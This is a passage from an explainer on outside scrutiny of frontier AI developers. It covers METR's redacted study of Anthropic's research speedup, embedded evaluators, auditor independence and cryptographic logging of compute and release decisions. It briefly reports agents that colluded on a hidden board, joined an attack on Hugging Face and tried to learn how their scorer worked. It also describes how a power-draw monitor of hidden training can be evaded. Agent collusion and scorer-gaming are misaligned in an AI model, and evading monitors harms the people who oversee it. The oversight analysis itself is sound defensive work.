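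The access mattered most for the unreleased models, which outsiders could not have included in their analysis. Anthropic had finished training three of these models between July and October. An outsider who plotted only the public models could reasonably have concluded that the Mythos models were a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. Thezvi notes that adding the new internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in a recent Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

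METR still depended heavily on Anthropic. It worked most closely with two employees, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed researchers on the subject, and they collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the results. METR could recalculate growth rates from internal benchmark scores, which is much better than asking staff how fast things were going, but Anthropic supplied the scores. In the terms of *Frontier AI Auditing*, METR's access was close to AAL-2 for this one question. The study did not cover the board, the trust or the release process.

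### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and say whether the findings depended on it. METR published its highest-level conclusions freely, but wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them.

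Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would add to the danger METR was worried about. He thought the company had made the right decision, and said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

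His argument is plausible, because a competitor would want to know why Anthropic's research has sped up. But a company with something to hide could make the same argument, and readers of the public version can't tell which evidence Anthropic removed for which reason. METR's right to describe the gaps helps. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so Anthropic could not present the shortened report as complete.

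The redactions affected some conclusions much more than others. Readers can examine the AECI estimate in some detail, but they can't see most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out. Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow its progress. The public therefore has decent evidence that Anthropic sped up, but has to rely on METR's judgement about why it did and whether it is likely to continue. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question.

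An earlier METR pilot ended differently. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how METR studied the danger from misbehaving AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except in places that METR marked. Companies can probably be more open about how their agents misbehave than about how they build better agents.

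Someone with power over the company could also read the full version. Thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Members of Congress could then compare the 100 pages with the public version, and competitors would not get a roadmap unless someone leaked the pages.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic asked for this scrutiny partly because its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company says is not close. The other is to "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year, relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it ever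 sustained without such help.

To meet the policy's threshold, the pace must double, it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must be likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. METR's estimates are close to the threshold. If AI caused 80% of a rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. That would fall short if the policy required AI alone to double the pace, but it requires only that AI be a substantial part of the cause.

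Anthropic changed its public position several times in three months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Acceleration by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of the report | Best estimate just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards |
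| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

The difference between the two August versions is the best example so far of what an inspector can catch. METR read both and calculated that the private figures for one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but a reader would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was safely short of the threshold, when the company privately thought it might already have crossed it. Brinsa adds that Anthropic also thought its private estimate was more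 likely to be too high than too low, which partly defends the wording.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR, but she was writing for herself, had not worked on the study and had not seen the unredacted report, so her post is a reading of the public evidence and should not count as a second inspection.

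On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. Anthropic gave the short answer five days later, in the second amendment to the prospectus. Gizmodo read the amendment the same way, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. By 12 November Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the amendment, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and that further reports would follow.

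It isn't clear whether METR's work changed Anthropic's mind. On 2 November, three days before METR published, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold. But the company had to read METR's draft to redact it, so it may have known the findings by then. Anthropic could also have reached the same conclusion from its own data.

Because Anthropic based its decision on expectations, it could act before the evidence was complete, which is sensible when benchmark scores reflect past research. But the decision is also harder to check, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it considered or how much acceleration it expected, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish. The admission did not obviously hurt Anthropic either, since a company about to sell shares may be glad to tell investors that its product is speeding up its research.

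Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to crossing the threshold by keeping records of critical AI development and having AI search them for signs of misconduct by staff or models. It also plans more ambitious security research, and alignment assessments that cover the models' internals as well as their behaviour. Crossing the threshold does not oblige it to stop anything. Outsiders can now check the next Risk Report for the planned measures. If most of them are missing, the threshold will have had little effect, even though Anthropic declared it crossed.

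### Six people with company laptops

On 15 October 2026, while the eleven-week study was still running, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement, the closest to the embedded evaluator. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

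Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator must meet. The evaluator must have the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. It must also be financially and operationally independent, have access to how models are trained and protected, and be free to publish. Anthropic has created three tiers of evaluator, and only those in the top two are free to publish.

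| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic can't veto a METR publication in the third tier. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, whereas the terms of the eleven-week study let it remove anything that was not public. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. This gives a group with a good reputation real power, because a company that hides an embarrassing fact by calling it a trade secret risks having that reported in the press.

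Press accounts differ on what the categories are. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. CNA and Infobae describe the same three as things METR won't see at all. The answer affects how much of the November report Anthropic could have removed under the new rules. The reasons for a research speedup are not customer data or legal advice, and many of them may have nothing to do with architecture. If those three are the only categories, Anthropic would probably have had to leave in much of METR's evidence.

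Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Large banks have bigger, rotating teams of examiners and decades of experience with the process. He still prefers having the six to having none, and suggests watching whether their number grows as the models become more capable.

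A more basic difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator. A bank cannot choose them, limit what they see to three tiers or ask them to leave.

Six people could still settle some disputes that outsiders cannot. When Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next training run, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. An evaluator with a company laptop could look up the old schedule and the first training job in a morning. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at more capable ones, with an exemption for safety and security work. An evaluator could check this from the job records, but it would take longer because somebody has to decide which jobs are exempt.

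The embedded team may find it harder to check what the board does. Access equal to that of a risk assessment team is very good for studying models and safeguards, but companies don't usually show such teams the minutes of board meetings. Directors' discussions often include legal advice, which METR may not see. If the Long-Term Benefit Trust objected to a launch, METR might hear about it from a colleague but be unable to read the record. Anthropic could fix this by giving METR the minutes of the board's safety and risk committee, with the legal advice removed.

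### OpenAI's invitations

OpenAI gave outsiders access after an accident, the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each published a report on it on 26 August 2026, as Fortune recorded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not meant to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. METR had to read the agents' logs and reasoning to reach findings like these, and no outsider could have got that material without OpenAI's help.

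The two outside reports may not be fully independent of each other, because Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt helped METR read the logs. METR also limited its investigation to the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration", the scope given in the report's title. Outsiders can learn a great deal about the agents from it, but very little about how OpenAI governs itself, because METR did not examine who at the company approved the test or what the Safety and Security Committee knew.

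METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its work, also includes evaluations of several OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. But unlike a permanent placement, a visit to study one model or one accident starts when the company decides, and it gives the evaluator no chance to notice a problem that nobody has thought to ask about.

Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. OpenAI does not appear to have published terms comparable to Anthropic's three tiers, and in October the three safety researchers it had dismissed were still asking it to keep the promise. According to CNA, both companies initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on.

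### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains that METR takes no payment from the companies and is funded by donations. However, the companies give it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. METR used most of the tokens from Anthropic to analyse data for the study. It also uses tokens from AI companies in its other research and engineering, so it would lose a resource for that work if a company stopped providing them.

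Access is probably worth more to METR than the tokens, because it can't do this work without getting inside the leading companies, however much money it has. Nothing public appears to prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement or choosing a more lenient evaluator next year. METR might therefore soften a finding to keep its access, even if nobody asked it to, and outsiders wouldn't see what it had left out.

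METR's record so far suggests that it hasn't been timid. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticised the company's use of a staff survey, including the sample size and the framing of the questions. Anthropic gave METR more access after that review, which is some evidence that it tolerates criticism. The evidence would be stronger if METR had found Anthropic's models too dangerous to use, but METR agreed with the company about catastrophic risk from the July models.

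Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a friendly auditor. People who move between a developer and an auditor would have to observe a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

There is good experimental evidence that such arrangements matter, though it comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Control plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to the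 treatment plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly on the treatment plants, which suggests that the incentives made the difference, not the auditors' characters.

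AI evaluators have the same basic conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, because the company they examine chooses them and can replace them. But they may be less compromised. The auditors sold a cheap service that plants had to buy, and the plants mostly wanted favourable reports, whereas METR takes no fee, publishes criticism and would lose its donors' trust if it were caught lying. The same reforms would not necessarily eliminate 80% of false assurances about AI.

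The repeat measurements would also be harder to arrange than in a chimney, where a technician can insert a second probe and compare the two readings. No instrument measures how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI, and METR's own staff disagreed about how to read the evidence. Repeat checks would work better for plain facts about structural commitments, such as whether a committee met in March, how many chip-hours a safety team used, or which models the company released without a review. A second evaluator could check a random sample of those facts without redoing the whole audit.

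The Gujarat study changed several things at once, so its results can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. Random assignment would be difficult for AI while so few groups have the expertise, and each new group that sees a company's secrets could leak them. A central fund would be easier. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their size, and a body they don't control could choose the evaluator and renew its contract. METR's preference for donations already removes the fee, but the company still chooses its evaluator.

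### What the law and the White House accord require

In 2024 California came close to requiring audits that would have covered governance. SB 1047 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to assess their internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had the power to do their job. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to disclose how far those assessors took part in assessing a new frontier model. It does not require an audit, and a company can comply by reporting that nobody from outside was involved.

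In Europe, developers that sign the AI Act's code of practice agree to let independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. This commitment is mainly about testing models, so an evaluator could do all the required tests without learning who in the company can stop a release.

Illinois's SB 315 addresses compulsory outside audits for frontier developers. How much of a company's governance such an audit covers depends on the standard the auditor must apply. If that standard is the company's own safety framework, the auditor can check for a veto or a review board only if the framework promises one. A framework with few commitments would leave the auditor little to check.

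California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Such a register could help outsiders find out who an auditor is and whether others have complained, but it does not oblige any developer to hire an auditor or open its board minutes.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes further on governance than any of these except the vetoed bill. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). But it is voluntary, and President Trump conceded that no court will enforce it when he called it "morally binding". A company could appoint its usual accounting firm,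 give it a narrow brief and keep the report private. In the meantime, outsiders can check whether each of the six companies has named its auditor and its board committee, and whether the auditor may publish its findings.

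## Signed records and hardware attestation

An evaluator inside a company still depends on the records the company keeps. Access to those records is much less useful if staff can secretly edit last month's job log or rewrite a committee's decision after an accident. *Attestation* is meant to solve this problem. It is a signed statement, by a person or by hardware, that a record or computation is what someone claims it is.

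*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report led by Miles Brundage, examined how AI developers could make claims that other people can check, mainly claims that AI systems are safe, secure, fair or private. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the idea to computing power. He proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that developers keep enough records to show inspectors how they produced it. Inspectors would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could stockpile large numbers of untracked chips. Shavit wanted to enforce limits on large training runs, but checking a promise to set aside computing power for safety work requires much the same evidence.

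### The building blocks

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a document today and the document itself next year, and readers can confirm that the company hasn't changed it. Cryptographers call this a commitment. If the document is short and predictable, the company has to add a long random number before hashing it. Otherwise, if a record could only be "approved" or "refused", an outsider could hash both words and see which one matched.

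A digital signature identifies who vouched for a file. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file, but it doesn't show that the contents are true.

An append-only log is a list that people can add to but can't secretly alter. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. If a company publishes the latest hash every day, anyone who saved an earlier one can detect tampering. Web browsers already rely on public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates.

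A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer, which *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares to a small encrypted computer inside an ordinary one. The machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside the enclave. When it starts, the chip signs a fingerprint of its software with a key that nobody can extract. An outsider can then confirm remotely which program is running, provided they trust the chip's manufacturer.

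A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover commits to the data and then answers random challenges, which a prover with a false result would almost certainly fail. This method doesn't rely on the chip's manufacturer, but it takes far more computing power.

### Proving a compute share without revealing the research

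Suppose a developer says that 6% of its research compute goes to safety, as Anthropic did for one week in July 2026, and wants outsiders to be able to check the figure. It could combine the building blocks as follows.

1. Whoever starts a job labels it "safety" or "capability".
2. When the job ends, the hardware signs a record of which chips it used, for how long, and the hashes of its code and label.
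3. The record enters an append-only log, and the company publishes the log's latest hash every day.
4. At the end of the quarter, the company publishes the total chip-hours under each label. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the totals match the log without revealing any individual job.
5. A verifier picks jobs at random, and the company shows the verifier the code and data for those jobs only.

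Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme, which relies on similar records, would also link each research job to its owner and to any other jobs or AI agents it started. These links matter because agents now start so much of the work. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If a researcher labelled one agent's task as safety and that agent started a hundred other jobs, a verifier could trace all of them back to the researcher.

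The jobs to be checked must be picked at random, so that the company can't predict them and the verifier can't use the selection to look for trade secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin-flip protocol for a similar purpose. Here, the company and the verifier would each choose a secret number and publish its hash. They would then reveal both numbers and combine them to select the jobs, so neither side could control the result. If they do this after the company has published the log's hash, the company can't relabel jobs to suit the draw.

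The verifier should weight its random sample of jobs by compute, as in Dean and Larsen's public sample. Otherwise, a company could hide one very large mislabelled training run among thousands of tiny jobs. To weight the sample this way, the verifier would number every chip-hour in the log, pick numbers at random, and check the jobs that used those chip-hours.

If the company has mislabelled 1% of its compute, each draw has a 99% chance of missing the false labels. The chance that 300 draws all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier would find at least one mislabelled job about 95% of the time. The number of draws needed depends on how small a fraud the verifier wants to catch, not on the size of the company. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that detecting 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence would take 3,200 draws. A sample of 30, the number Dean and Larsen suggest for public project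 descriptions, would catch 1% mislabelling only about 26% of the time.

A verifier who suspects the company of inflating its safety share can do much better by sampling only the jobs labelled "safety". Suppose the company reports 6% and the true share is 5%. Only 1% of all compute is falsely labelled, but that is a sixth of the compute labelled "safety". Seventeen draws from the "safety" jobs would turn up a false label about 95% of the time, and the company would have to reveal much less of its research.

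These calculations assume that the verifier recognises every false label. If it recognises only half, the chance of catching 1% mislabelling with 300 draws from the whole log falls from 95% to 78%.

### How the compute log could fail

Hardware can sign a false label as easily as a true one. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) says that cryptography can guarantee a record's integrity, but somebody outside has to check whether the record is true. The paper warns that without such checks, signed records could become "compliance theater". It also argues that signatures make lying riskier, because investigators can prove a claim was false instead of merely disputing it. For instance, a manager who signed a "safety" label on a capability run could not later blame someone else for altering the record.

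Sampling also can't find a job that never entered the log. A company could raise its reported safety share by running capability research on chips it left out of the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into unrecorded work at known data centres and work at undeclared ones.

Financial accounts could help reveal undeclared data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. If a log for those six months showed far fewer research chip-hours than that money could buy, some chips would probably be missing from the log. Chip prices vary so much that this comparison could reveal only a large omission.

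At known data centres, a verifier could monitor electricity use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model trained on the current from declared work flagged anything that didn't match. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

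The weak point was the reference recording of declared work. Kimpson used 340 five-second windows to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 windows of training to them stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training, and the verifier would have seen no sign that anything was wrong. An operator could therefore evade the monitor by running some training during the reference recording.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) instead used labelled recordings of 17 models to recognise training. Kimpson reports that the method was 97% accurate on unfamiliar types of model, but that one disguise reduced detection to between 48% and 88% until the researchers added a second test. These methods distinguish training from other work, so they would help to show that a log is complete. They can't distinguish safety training from capability training, so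 they wouldn't show that the log's labels are right.

The hardware that signs the records may also be untrustworthy. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves. Some manufacturers have a stake in the result. Google designs many of the chips that Google DeepMind uses, so it would be vouching for its own records. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic and supply some of its chips. Anthropic also uses chips from Nvidia and AMD, so a complete log would need compatible signatures from all four manufacturers.

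Chips that could securely meter their own use are probably years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that on-chip metering still needed research. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have the feature. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

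Cloud companies' billing records are available now. Amazon, for example, could sign a statement of how many chip-hours it sold to Anthropic, which would make the total harder to falsify. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures without an independent technical check.

### A sealed record of each release decision

A log of release decisions would be much simpler than a compute log, which would contain millions of jobs, because a committee might review only a dozen models a year. Before each launch, the committee would record the model it had reviewed, the test reports it had read, its decision and any conditions. Each member would sign the document with a personal key that management did not hold. The committee would then add a random number to the document, hash the result, and publish the hash with a date and a serial number.

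Competitors would learn only that a review had taken place. A year later, or sooner if a regulator asked, the committee would give the document and the random number to an auditor, who would recalculate the hash. If it matched, the auditor would know that nobody had invented or strengthened an objection after the launch.

The serial numbers prevent a committee from publishing the hashes of two documents, one approving a model and one refusing it, and later revealing whichever makes the committee look better. If each review has a single number, tied to a single document, an auditor can ask to see them all. The public could also tell from the latest number how many reviews there had been.

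The document should include a hash of the model, so that a company can't get approval for one version and launch another. Customers can't calculate the hash of a model they can't download, but in the design by Schnabl and colleagues, an enclave gives users a signed statement that links each answer to the hash of the model that produced it. If the committee published the approved hash at launch, customers could compare the two.

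A company could also make its release software require the committee's signature. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a system like this for AI agents that deploy software. The system refuses each deployment request until it has valid signatures from automated testing, code review and a security scan. The signatures must be unexpired and specific to that request. Engineers with enough access at an AI developer could probably still bypass such a system, but the launch would then have no matching approval in the log.

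None of this shows that the committee thought seriously about its decision. The record is equally valid whether the five directors sign after ten minutes or after a month studying the test results. The log could record when each director opened the reports, but a director can open a report without reading it. The log would also omit objections that a director raised by phone and then dropped, and models that staff withdrew before review. An auditor would have to interview the people involved to learn about those.

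### What researchers have built and what it costs

No AI developer appears to have published a hardware attestation or cryptographic proof of a governance claim, such as a compute share or a committee's veto. The working systems attest to technical facts, such as which model was tested or which software is running.

Schnabl and colleagues built one of these systems. They ran three safety and capability benchmarks on a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model inside an Amazon enclave. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. The enclave ran on general-purpose processors, which are slow for this work. The paper lists a price of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) with the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it lists for the AI chip. It reports the overhead as 21.7 times, but that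 figure matches its prices for the same processors without an enclave. A version using AI chips with built-in enclaves should cost much less.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) comes closer to a log of conduct. It describes an AI service on attested hardware that must log a signed declaration before passing information to its provider. In a test, the user and the provider retrieved identical copies of a report the service had disclosed. The log covers what the service reveals about its users, so a company would need a separate one for decisions by its staff or directors.

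Newer AI chips have a confidential mode that extends the enclave to the chip. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured how much this mode slows Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200. The table compares their results with the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof.

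| Method | Task | Overhead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential mode, H100 | Answering prompts | Responses take about 21 to 30% longer | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
| Confidential mode, H100 | Answering prompts while switching between models | About 31 to 41% less output | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| Confidential mode, B200 | Answering prompts with well-configured software | About 1 to 3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
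| Confidential mode, B200 | Answering prompts with standard software | 30 to 40% penalty | Asad and Grunseid |
| Confidential mode, eight B200s | Training | 10 to 13% penalty | Asad and Grunseid |
| Zero-knowledge proof, A100 | One step of fine-tuning a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | Two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step | Xia and colleagues |

Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in low figures, though they note that Nvidia reports similar results. They did not measure how long attestation itself takes or test whether the protection works. They also used a single machine with eight chips, while the largest training runs use many thousands.

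Even on their figures, running all research in confidential mode would add a lot of overhead. A company that lost 10 to 13% of its research compute this way would lose about twice as much as Anthropic says it spends on safety work. The company would lose less if it ran jobs normally, signed a record of each one, and used enclaves only to examine the jobs that the verifier picks.

Zero-knowledge proofs of whole training runs are much further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids proving every step by certifying only that the finished model reaches a claimed result on inputs the auditor chooses. Xia and colleagues report that this takes 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters. But the certificate only shows how well the model performs, so auditors can't use it to check how many chip-hours a safety team received.

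Baker and colleagues, writing about agreements between countries, conclude that many of the hardware methods have not yet been built or stress-tested and that states could probably evade them for now. Checks on a compute pledge can start without them. Hashing a day's job records takes almost no computing power, and an embedded evaluator could check a sample by hand. A company that started this month could still mislabel jobs, but it could no longer rewrite the labels after a journalist or regulator asked about them.

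### When executives sign

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, relies on attestation by people. With each quarterly and annual report, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful.

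The evidence on whether certification works is mixed. In 2002 the SEC ordered executives at more than 900 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no meaningful stock market reaction, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures. Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their executives certified, perhaps because banks' accounts are harder for outsiders to judge.

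Certification may also change behaviour without changing prices. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounts less after the Act, but changed business decisions more often to improve reported earnings. The Act introduced many other reforms, so the study can't isolate the effect of the signatures.

Prosecutors can also find it hard to prove what an executive knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, of charges that included false certification, although several former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in fraud at the company.

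If Anthropic put its safety compute share in an annual report, its executives' certification would cover that figure too. Dean and Larsen expect legal liability would prompt a lot of checking inside companies, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't lying. Many listed companies already ask lower-level managers to sign for their own part of the accounts. Similarly, the manager who allocates computing power could sign for the chip-hours, and the chair of the safety committee could sign for the number of reviews.

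The executives who signed the White House accord in September 2026 were promising what their companies would do, so no existing record could prove them wrong that day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump published their signatures with the two-page text. They would have taken on more risk by signing a statement that "the safety committee reviewed all 12 models we launched this year", because an investigator who found a thirteenth launch could show that it was false.
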